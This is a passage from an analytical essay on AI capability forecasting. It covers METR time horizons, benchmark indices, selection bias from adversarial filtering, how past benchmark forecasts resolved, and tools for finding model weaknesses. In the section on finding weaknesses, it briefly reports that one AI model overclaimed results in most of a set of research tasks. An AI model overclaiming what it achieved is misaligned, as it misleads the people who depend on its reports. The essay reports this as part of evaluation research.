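An error that varies with task length changes the slope of the trend line, as probably happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates were shorter than the times METR's contractors needed, mainly on the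 easiest tasks.

Suppose annotators estimate 5 minutes for tasks that take contractors 20, but both agree on the 80-minute tasks. A model series that went from 20 to 80 minutes in 286 days by the contractors' times would have doubled twice, once every 143 days. By the annotators' times, it would have gone from 5 to 80 minutes, which is four doublings at about 70 days each. The real errors were surely less regular, but errors of this kind could halve the doubling time even if the tasks were not filtered against models.

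The estimated doubling time also depends on the period chosen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 143 days covers roughly the middle of those periods. It is based on only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, so one or two releases can change it substantially.

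### The latest trend and the limit of the suite

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. News reports compare this with an earlier figure of four months, which is close to ryan_greenblatt's rate for 2025 and much shorter than the 207 days in the original paper. The horizon grows about tenfold a year if it doubles every 3.6 months, compared with a little more than threefold if it doubles every 207 days.

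The week-long figure is well above 16 hours, the limit for reliable measurements on METR's previous suite, so it depends on tasks METR has added since. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR has far fewer of them and more often has to guess how long people would take. For Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The argument for trusting the slope is also weaker for these tasks, because an error in the estimated times of the longest ones barely affects early models, which fail them anyway, and so moves only the recent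 end of the line.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its human completion times. METR normally averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

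No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so the estimated horizons of recent models would be too short and the estimated trend too slow.

The level and the slope matter differently depending on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and extrapolates it at two rates:

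| Doubling time | Wait for a 167-hour horizon (one working month) | Wait for a 2,000-hour horizon (one working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 207 days | 14 months | 38 months |

If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the forecast shifts by 1.2 doublings, or about 4 months at the faster rate, whichever target the forecaster chooses. That is more than half of the 7-month forecast but only a fifth of the 20-month one. The choice of rate changes the forecast by 7 months for the first target and 18 for the second, so it matters most over long periods.

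Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of METR's previous suite without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They fitted one flexible curve for all models, and it predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

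Several quick doublings in the flat stretch would therefore be weak evidence of faster progress. Recent models are far above that stretch, in a range where doublings are more alike, at least up to the longest tasks in the data. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself. The method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it doesn't force the points onto a line.

Future results also need not follow the fitted trend. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, looks exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling. Forecasters therefore can't determine from the data so far when growth will slow. Kwa and colleagues state that most of their uncertainty comes from possible future changes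 in the trend and doubts about whether their tasks resemble real work, neither of which is included in their confidence interval.

The November update also included open-ended tasks, on which models did much worse. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on automatically scored tasks can't be applied to such open-ended work without a separate measurement.

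### Joining benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use only benchmark scores, whereas METR needs human completion times for every task. Their "Rosetta Stone" fits the equation score = σ( α(C − D) ) to 38 benchmarks at once, estimating an ability C for each of 179 models and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark. Ordinary item response theory treats each question as an item, but here each item is a whole benchmark.

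The method works even though the data contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. If models A and B both have scores on an easy benchmark, and B and C both have scores on a hard one, A and C can be compared through B. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those provide few such links. They then fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1.

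On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The equation doesn't include time, so the steady rise is a finding rather than an assumption.

Ho and colleagues also compared the abilities with METR's horizons, fitting a line on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, so ability accounts for most of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their formula implies that an increase of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The horizon would then double about every four months, although they give five months in their main text.

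Summarizing each model with one number loses some detail. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than the equation predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models show the reverse. A forecast for a single benchmark should account for these differences.

### Does selection bias leak into the index?

Filtering makes a benchmark harder for all models, and D absorbs that. It also tends to leave items of more similar difficulty, which α absorbs. But the equation has no term for the extra loss that affects only the screening models, so this loss has to show up in the other terms or in the residuals.

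Screening a test against a model has surprisingly little effect on that model's estimated ability. Scores near 0% or 100% barely change with ability, so they have little influence on the fit. For benchmarks with equal slopes, a score s has influence proportional to the square of s(1 − s), so a score of 50% counts about 28 times as much as one of 5%. If a screening model gets 5% on the test it screened and 50% on nine others, its estimated ability depends almost entirely on the other nine.

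Its successor has less protection. If it scores 97% on eight old tests and 50% on two new ones, the same rule gives the two new tests about 95% of the weight, and the newest tests are often filtered. Their estimated difficulty depends on how earlier models did on them. Suppose α is 3 and a screening model would normally score 10% on items this hard, but scores 5% because the items were chosen from those it failed. The test then appears 0.25 units harder than it is. A successor that scores 50% gets an ability equal to the test's difficulty, so its ability is also overestimated by 0.25 units. At 0.55 units a year, this overstates progress by five months.

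The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that only screening models connect the new tests to the old ones. Including other models of the same generation would bring the estimated difficulty back down. Without them, the error would recur with each generation of tests, and the index would rise too fast. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most of the scores on them lie on the flat part of the curve. They don't attribute this to filtering, but filtering would also make the estimates too high.

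Agreement with METR's horizons is only partly reassuring. A correlation across models whose horizons range from minutes to hours can be high even if the newest model is misplaced by five months. The four-month doubling time isn't independent evidence either, because Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to convert one scale into the other. A direct test would be to remove each screening model's scores on the benchmarks it screened, repeat the fit and check whether the newest models' positions change. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with a list of screening models could run this test.

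Such a test matters most when someone uses an index to detect a change of pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models. METR thinks AI probably caused much of it but cites no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On Epoch AI's scale, a new leak of 0.25 units a year would raise the measured rate from 0.55 to 0.80, an apparent 1.45-fold acceleration. A leak of that size couldn't produce all of a 1.9-fold change, but it could produce a substantial part.

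Converting an index into time horizons adds another source of error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's and Google's figures on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models.

A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast without changing the growth rate. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the growth rate on benchmarks won't carry over to the companies' own work either. But four months at one company is a short record, and some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses.

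### Do economic benchmarks need a trend of their own?

To forecast how well AI will do paid work, a forecaster could extrapolate a general index or a benchmark such as GDPval. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether economic benchmarks measure anything that a general index misses. The data came from a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, which covered 421 model configurations (the same model at two reasoning settings counts twice) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are proxies for professional work or for tasks in which a model acts by using tools. The main tests used the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

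Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why models that do well on one test do well on others. The analysis found only one, and the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate group. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Newer models tended to score higher on this factor, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on it. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, just short of the plan's preset threshold of 15.

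Next, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better than one did, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain also appeared for the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't specific to economic ones, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks were still available to help predict it. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four together.

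This supports using a general index to fill gaps in a short economic series, preferably together with the individual benchmarks it was built from. It doesn't show that the two kinds of benchmark rise at the same rate, because Zhu rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread before comparing them, which removes the differences in level and slope that selection creates. The wide set and the filtered set in the first example would correlate almost perfectly, even though a straight line through the early scores gave a wrong forecast for only one of them.

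### Using the transcripts of solved tasks

Models' written work keeps changing after a benchmark saturates and its scores level off. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether that work can be used to extend a series. The researchers used models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the abilities of models from the next. They treated an item as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. They based each new model's prediction only on transcripts of saturated items it had solved, so the prediction could not draw on the number of correct answers. They then measured the model's true ability on the harder items using item response theory.

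The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26. Estimating every new model's ability as the average of the reference models produced an error 5.3 times as large. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using features such as their length, did not reliably beat that baseline.

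Hiding the models' reasoning made predictions worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding their tool use also made them worse in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding. The method is therefore limited for closed models, whose developers often withhold the reasoning.

Filtering removes these items. The results suggest that benchmark builders who discard solved items should at least keep the transcripts, since the transcripts may help compare later models once the filtered set also saturates.

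The method is least reliable when a trend breaks. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which worked through problems differently from the reference models, so a forecaster relying on the transcripts would have missed the acceleration. Transcripts can fill in a saturated series while models work in much the same way, but measuring a new kind of model requires new, harder items.

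### Choosing a series to extrapolate

1. Decide what the forecast is about. To predict what share of a job AI will be able to do, start from a naturally sampled series. A filtered series can predict when that benchmark will saturate, and its slope can show the pace of progress.
2. Use one fixed set of items, with the same marking and test setup throughout. If the version changed, link the two parts through anchor models before fitting anything.
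3. Replace scores from the screening run with fresh ones, then fit the trend with and without the screening models. If the slope changes a lot, rely on the fit without them.
4. Leave out scores near the floor or the ceiling. Reasonable limits are 10% and 90% of the range between random guessing and the highest score that faulty items allow. If only three or four models remain, a joint index is probably a better choice than a line through them.
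5. Fit ability rather than the raw score. Use item difficulties if the builder has published results for each item, and otherwise take the logit of the total, corrected for guessing and faulty items. For time horizons, fit the logarithm of the time.
6. Fit the whole period and the last two years separately, then repeat both fits without the newest model. Give the range of dates that results. With METR's data, the two rates in the table above put a working-year horizon anywhere from mid-2028 to early 2030.
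7. Turn any doubt about the level into time by dividing it by the yearly slope. On Epoch AI's scale, an error of 0.25 units is about five months, which matters for a forecast of next year's models and much less for one about 2030.
8. Compare the result with a series built in another way. If a filtered benchmark speeds up and a naturally sampled one doesn't, check the screening models, the test setup and the faulty items before forecasting faster progress.

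## How forecasts on each kind of benchmark turned out

Raw scores on a filtered benchmark tend to rise slowly and then quickly, so people who extend them by eye should mispredict later scores more often than on other tests. Enough forecasts have now resolved to check this roughly.

Most of the forecasts come from three sources. The first is a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked readers around the start of 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish. The second is LEAP, a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost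 everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), one panellist compared the panel's forecasts and his own with the results. The third is Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

| Benchmark | How builders chose the items | Forecast | Result | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | real software fixes, selected by fixed rules and human review | 88% at end of 2025 | 80.9% | −0.5 |
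| Cybench | tasks from professional hacking competitions | 62% at end of 2025 | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld | simple, realistic computer tasks | 60% at end of 2025 | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| RE-Bench | seven open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 at end of 2025 | 1.13 | (own scale) |
| FrontierMath | problems that mathematicians wrote to be very hard | 40% at end of 2025 | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| FrontierMath | the same, with later corrections | 32% at end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | +3.5 |
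| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | difficult programming problems | 14% at end of 2026 (median expert) | 33% around the end of 2025 | at least +1.1 |
| Remote Labor Index | finished freelance projects | about 30% at end of 2026 | 41.3% by November 2026 | +0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions that leading models failed | over 50% "plausible" by end of 2025 | 55.5% in August 2026 | (no clear forecast) |

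The last column is the result minus the forecast, both in logits, so a positive number means models did better than expected. RE-Bench uses a scale where 0 is the performance of the code a model starts from and 1 is that of human experts.

### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest forecasters overestimated the score on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that its tasks suited reasoning models and that companies would tune their models for it, since Anthropic often lists it first when announcing a model. Others expected scores to reach saturation quickly because they had already reached 72%.

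In its review, Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks held the score down, because earlier estimates put them at 5% to 10% of the benchmark and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the many models it had tested. But OpenAI later audited the tasks and found serious faults in at least 16% of them, so the forecasts may have been more accurate about the models' ability than about their scores.

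Forecasts on Cybench were 20 points too low. A few dozen forecasters explained their reasoning, and Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes in its review. Some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend and just said the tasks were hard. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

A general tendency to expect fast progress helped forecasters on some of these questions and hurt them on others. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group's staff did particularly well on Cybench. But Jonas Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo overestimated it on RE-Bench.

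Two of the results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which more than doubled the forecast error in logits.

### Programming contests, freelance work and time horizons

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP panellists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. Todd, who had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025.

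The hard set had only 15 problems, though, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 12 percentage points for a score of 33% on 15 problems. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

For the Remote Labor Index, the forecast is the median of the distribution in Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*. Early in 2026, when the record was about 4%, traders put about half the probability below 30%, so they expected a large rise. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the median, but traders had given a third of the probability to scores of 40% or more. The question closes on 31 December and counts only official releases by Scale AI and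 the Center for AI Safety, so the final result may differ.

The AI Digest survey could not include GDPval, which came out later in 2025. That leaves two naturally sampled benchmarks in the table, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters overestimated progress on one and underestimated it on the other by about the same amount.

METR's time horizon is a length of time, so it doesn't fit the table. In April and May 2026, panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Todd reports that models had already reached three hours in April.

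By November, METR's 50% horizon was about a working week. The 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter, so it was probably between 7 and 10 hours. The experts' forecast was therefore too low by one to one and a half doublings, or four to six months at the latest rate. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but models may have reached it already. METR did not choose its tasks because models failed them, so filtering can't explain this error.

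### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has four tiers, built in different ways. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the whole benchmark as written and vetted by expert mathematicians and mentions no screening by models. The early models that Epoch AI tested on the first 300 problems solved less than 2% of them.

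Some authors did write with models in mind. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor describes making answers hard to guess as a critical constraint. But the available evidence suggests that the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were written to be hard rather than filtered by discarding the ones a model solved. It doesn't rule out that some authors tried their drafts on a model first.

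Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, was screened. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. Thirty of them competed to write such problems at a weekend meeting in May 2025 and came up with ten. Epoch AI had told applicants that they would work together on versions "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies".

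The forecasts in the table almost certainly concern Tiers 1 to 3. The survey took place before Tier 4 existed, and Todd's figure of 40% for the end of 2025 is close to what models scored on the lower tiers. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 19% on Tier 4. FrontierMath therefore provides no scored forecast for a filtered benchmark, despite its reputation as a test built to defeat AI.

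Two of the forecasts were for the same set of problems. One was nearly perfect and the other was the worst in the table. Todd made the worse forecast later, for a date a year further away, yet gave a lower number. The choice of problems can't explain the difference, because the problems were the same apart from corrections.

The AI Digest forecasters had some luck with timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. About two thirds of the forecasters on the survey's leaderboard answered after the announcement. Someone answering a few weeks earlier would have had to foresee that jump to forecast 40%.

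Todd attributes his miss to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. In logits, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% is 0.2.

Part of the gap between 32% and 94% comes from corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, 42% in total. The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

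If that third had been impossible to get right, a model that solves 94% of sound problems would have scored about 63% on the old version. Todd's forecast would then have been 1.3 logits too low instead of 3.5, still a large miss but much closer in size to the one on Cybench.

Scores also depend on test settings. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%, largely because OpenAI's version reasoned for much longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025, weeks before the survey's deadline, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per problem. The 40% forecast was therefore nearly perfect partly because of a change that no forecaster could have known about.

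### Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on their exam by the end of the year. They based this on earlier benchmarks, where scores had risen from near zero to near perfect in a short time. They gave no probability and didn't specify whether models could use tools such as web search.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. These scores cover the 2,158 text-only questions, with one answer per question. Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether the models had tools, so the scores shouldn't be added to a series of runs with tools or to a series without them.

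The August score allows only a rough estimate of when a model first passed 50%. o3-mini got 13.4% on the text questions in early 2025. A straight line from there to 55.5% in August 2026 passes through about 39% at the end of 2025, or 35% if the line is drawn in logits. If neither model had tools, Phan and colleagues were probably too optimistic about how well models would do without them. A model with web search may well have passed 50% sooner.

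Wrong answer keys also made a score of 50% harder to reach. If 15% to 25% of the questions are faulty and models get no credit on those, a model must answer 59% to 67% of the remaining questions correctly to score 50%.

### Whether filtered benchmarks surprise forecasters more

Humanity's Last Exam is the only clearly filtered benchmark in the table. Its one forecast was vague, came from the people who built it and may have been too high. It is therefore poor evidence about whether filtered benchmarks surprise forecasters more than naturally sampled ones.

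Results exceeded expectations on several tests that nobody filtered against models, including Cybench, METR's time horizons and LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which consist largely of existing contest and exam questions. The AI Digest forecasters did worse on revenue, which nobody designed to be hard for models, than on most of the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

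The forecast errors track a benchmark's starting score somewhat more closely than how its items were chosen. SWE-bench Verified was at 72% when most people made their forecasts, and those forecasts were too high. The other benchmarks with a percentage score in the survey and on the LEAP panel started at 35% or less, and forecasts for them were about right or too low. This pattern would fit people extending raw scores along a straight line instead of an S-curve. Adversarial filtering lowers a benchmark's scores, but so does writing very hard problems. Forecasts made after a filtered benchmark has reached 70% may well be too high.

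Other differences between the benchmarks could explain the misses just as well:

- **Domain.** Mathematics surprised people whatever the test. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.
- **Commercial attention.** Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and can see most of them with their solutions. Companies have less reason to work on a benchmark that nobody quotes in announcements.
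- **Reasoning models.** These arrived in late 2024 and helped most with mathematics and programming, where many of the hardest tests are.
- **The forecasters.** The AI Digest readers expected human-level AI unusually soon, and their median was close on most benchmarks. LEAP's experts were more cautious and further off.

The rows are also not independent. A single acceleration in AI progress would make every forecast from the same months too low, so nine rows contain much less information than nine independent trials would.

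In a fair test, a benchmark builder would draw two sets of items from the same candidate pool, one at random and one filtered against a current model, and ask the same people to forecast scores on both on the same day. Any difference in their errors would come from the filter or the lower starting score, and giving the forecasters practice with logits would help separate the two effects.

Until someone does that, the misses are more useful as a guide to how wide a forecast should be. Of the seven misses measured in logits, four were smaller than one logit, and in five the result was clearly above the forecast. For a forecast of 40%, one logit either way gives a range of 20% to 64%. A forecaster should treat any result in that range as unremarkable after a year or so, and leave more room above it than below.

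## Finding weaknesses and measuring how common they are

An accurate average score gives little idea of where a model still goes wrong. As in the spreadsheet example, a random sample of a good model's work contains few failures, and even fewer examples of any single weakness. Suppose a model fails 5% of its tasks, and one failure in 20 comes from misreading dates. That is one task in 400, so a researcher who wants ten examples needs about 4,000 randomly drawn tasks, or about 200 tasks that the model has already failed.

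Someone still has to run the model on 4,000 tasks to find those 200. After that, experts need to check the answer keys for only the 200 tasks, and other groups need to run their own models on only those 200.

Filtering isn't needed when failures are common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists the most frequent faults of eight models that each attempted the same 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, overclaimed in 77% of them. But a fault that affects one task in 400 would probably not appear in any of the 100.

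### Error types in Adversarial NLI

The development sets of Adversarial NLI contain 3,200 sentence pairs, all of which fooled a model. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, a linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the kinds of reasoning that each pair requires, using a scheme of 40 types. A second linguist labelled 200 of the pairs, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the broad types and 75% on the narrower ones. One pair can involve several types:

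| What the pair requires | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inference, such as negation and comparison | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Unusual syntax, implied meaning or wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Facts or plausibility judgements from outside the text | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

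A few hundred failures are enough to estimate such a mix. Nie and colleagues had labelled only 500 pairs per round and found numbers in 38% of those from round 1, close to the linguist's 40.8%. The set's official labels are also fairly accurate, since the linguist disagreed with only 2% to 3% of them.

Most of the drop in the first row probably came from the new texts introduced in round 3, rather than from models becoming better with numbers. The large drop came in that round, when the passages stopped coming only from Wikipedia. Numbers matter in 39.7% of all Wikipedia pairs, compared with 10.5% of those from how-to articles and 3.5% of those from fiction. The first two rounds, which used only Wikipedia, also average 39.7%, so the share among round 3's Wikipedia pairs can't have been much lower. The second model had trained on data from round 1, which the linguists suggest as a possible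 reason for the drop in round 2, but that drop is only 2.3 points, about the size of its standard error.

The mix also depends on the people who wrote the sentences. A writer who notices that the model makes mistakes with ages will write more sentences about ages. So the 40.8% is a share of the successful tricks in round 1, and the mix of errors the model makes in ordinary use could be quite different.

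### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A did the same for photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories in which a mistake would be glaring, like taking a Persian cat for a candle rather than mixing up two breeds of terrier. They downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as iNaturalist, then ran two versions of the classifier ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, and chose clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 were left after the filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 went into the benchmark.

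Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found several recurring errors. Classifiers relied on backgrounds, for example associating snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. They also overgeneralised shapes, and mistook thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. In successive pictures of a swimming alligator, the prediction jumped between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Classifiers not used in the filtering also failed. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, while the graduate students who built the set recognised roughly 90% of the images.

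The finished benchmark doesn't show how often these errors occur. The share of downloaded dragonfly photographs that passed the filter, 11%, gives some indication, but users who see only the final 80 can't work out that figure. They also can't tell which confusions are most common, because the limit of 15 removed most examples of the frequent ones.

The causes of the failures were also less clear than they looked. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) enlarged each ImageNet-A image and cropped it to the centre, which raised ResNet-50's score from 0.09% to 14.58%. In the additional images it got right, the classifier could recognise the object once it filled more of the frame. The paper also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on an internet-scale collection of images. CLIP and ResNet-50 both score about 75% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP scores 71% on ImageNet-A.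 The errors that classifiers shared in 2019 were a real weakness of that generation, but they didn't carry over to a model trained differently.

### Automated search

Language models can now search for weaknesses. In *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 proposes five topics in a field such as history and writes 50 questions on each, using the relevant Wikipedia articles. The model under test answers without the articles. GPT-4 then receives the scores and proposes five more topics likely to be harder. After eight rounds, the program chooses one topic using a formula that favors difficulty, wide gaps between models and a ranking of models that older benchmarks would not predict. To exclude trivia, it considers only topics whose Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. A run costs about $15.

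Questions on the topics AutoBencher chose were much harder than those in existing tests. In economics, the best model's error rate was 5.6% on the existing tests and 32.1% on AutoBencher's. Few people would have thought to test models separately on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism.

Picking the worst of 40 topics can make bad luck look like a weakness. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its lowest score among 40 sets of 50 questions would still be around 68%. AutoBencher avoids most of this problem, a case of regression to the mean, by writing a new, larger set of questions on the chosen topic. Faulty questions are harder to avoid. Human checkers found wrong answers in about 5% of the questions, and one published sample about the Permian extinction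 is so garbled that a model could fail it without lacking knowledge of the subject.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, tested more recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their program starts from questions in an existing benchmark and builds a tree of new ones. At each step it either moves to a new topic or varies a question it has already asked. It follows the branch with the highest value of

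p̂ + β √( ln N / n ),

where p̂ is the share of failures among the n questions tried from that branch, N is the number tried from the branch above it, and β sets how strongly the search favours branches it has hardly explored. GPT-5.2 writes the questions, using web search and Python to establish the answers. The program then groups the failures by how the model went wrong.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, the failures on existing benchmarks formed four groups averaging 30 cases each. The failures ProbeLLM found formed ten groups averaging 11, so it found more kinds of failure from slightly fewer grouped cases. Each hard question cost less than ten cents. However, for the five models tested, between 32% and 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group.

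Grok 4.1 Fast failed 35% to 47% of ProbeLLM's questions, depending on the starting benchmark. Those rates depend on the search, because the formula steers it towards failures. Suppose a model fails 10% of questions on one topic and 50% on another. It fails 30% overall if the program divides its questions equally between the topics, but 46% if 90% of the questions are on the second topic. Huang and colleagues found that searching deeper raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks, although the models stayed the same.

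### How often a weakness occurs

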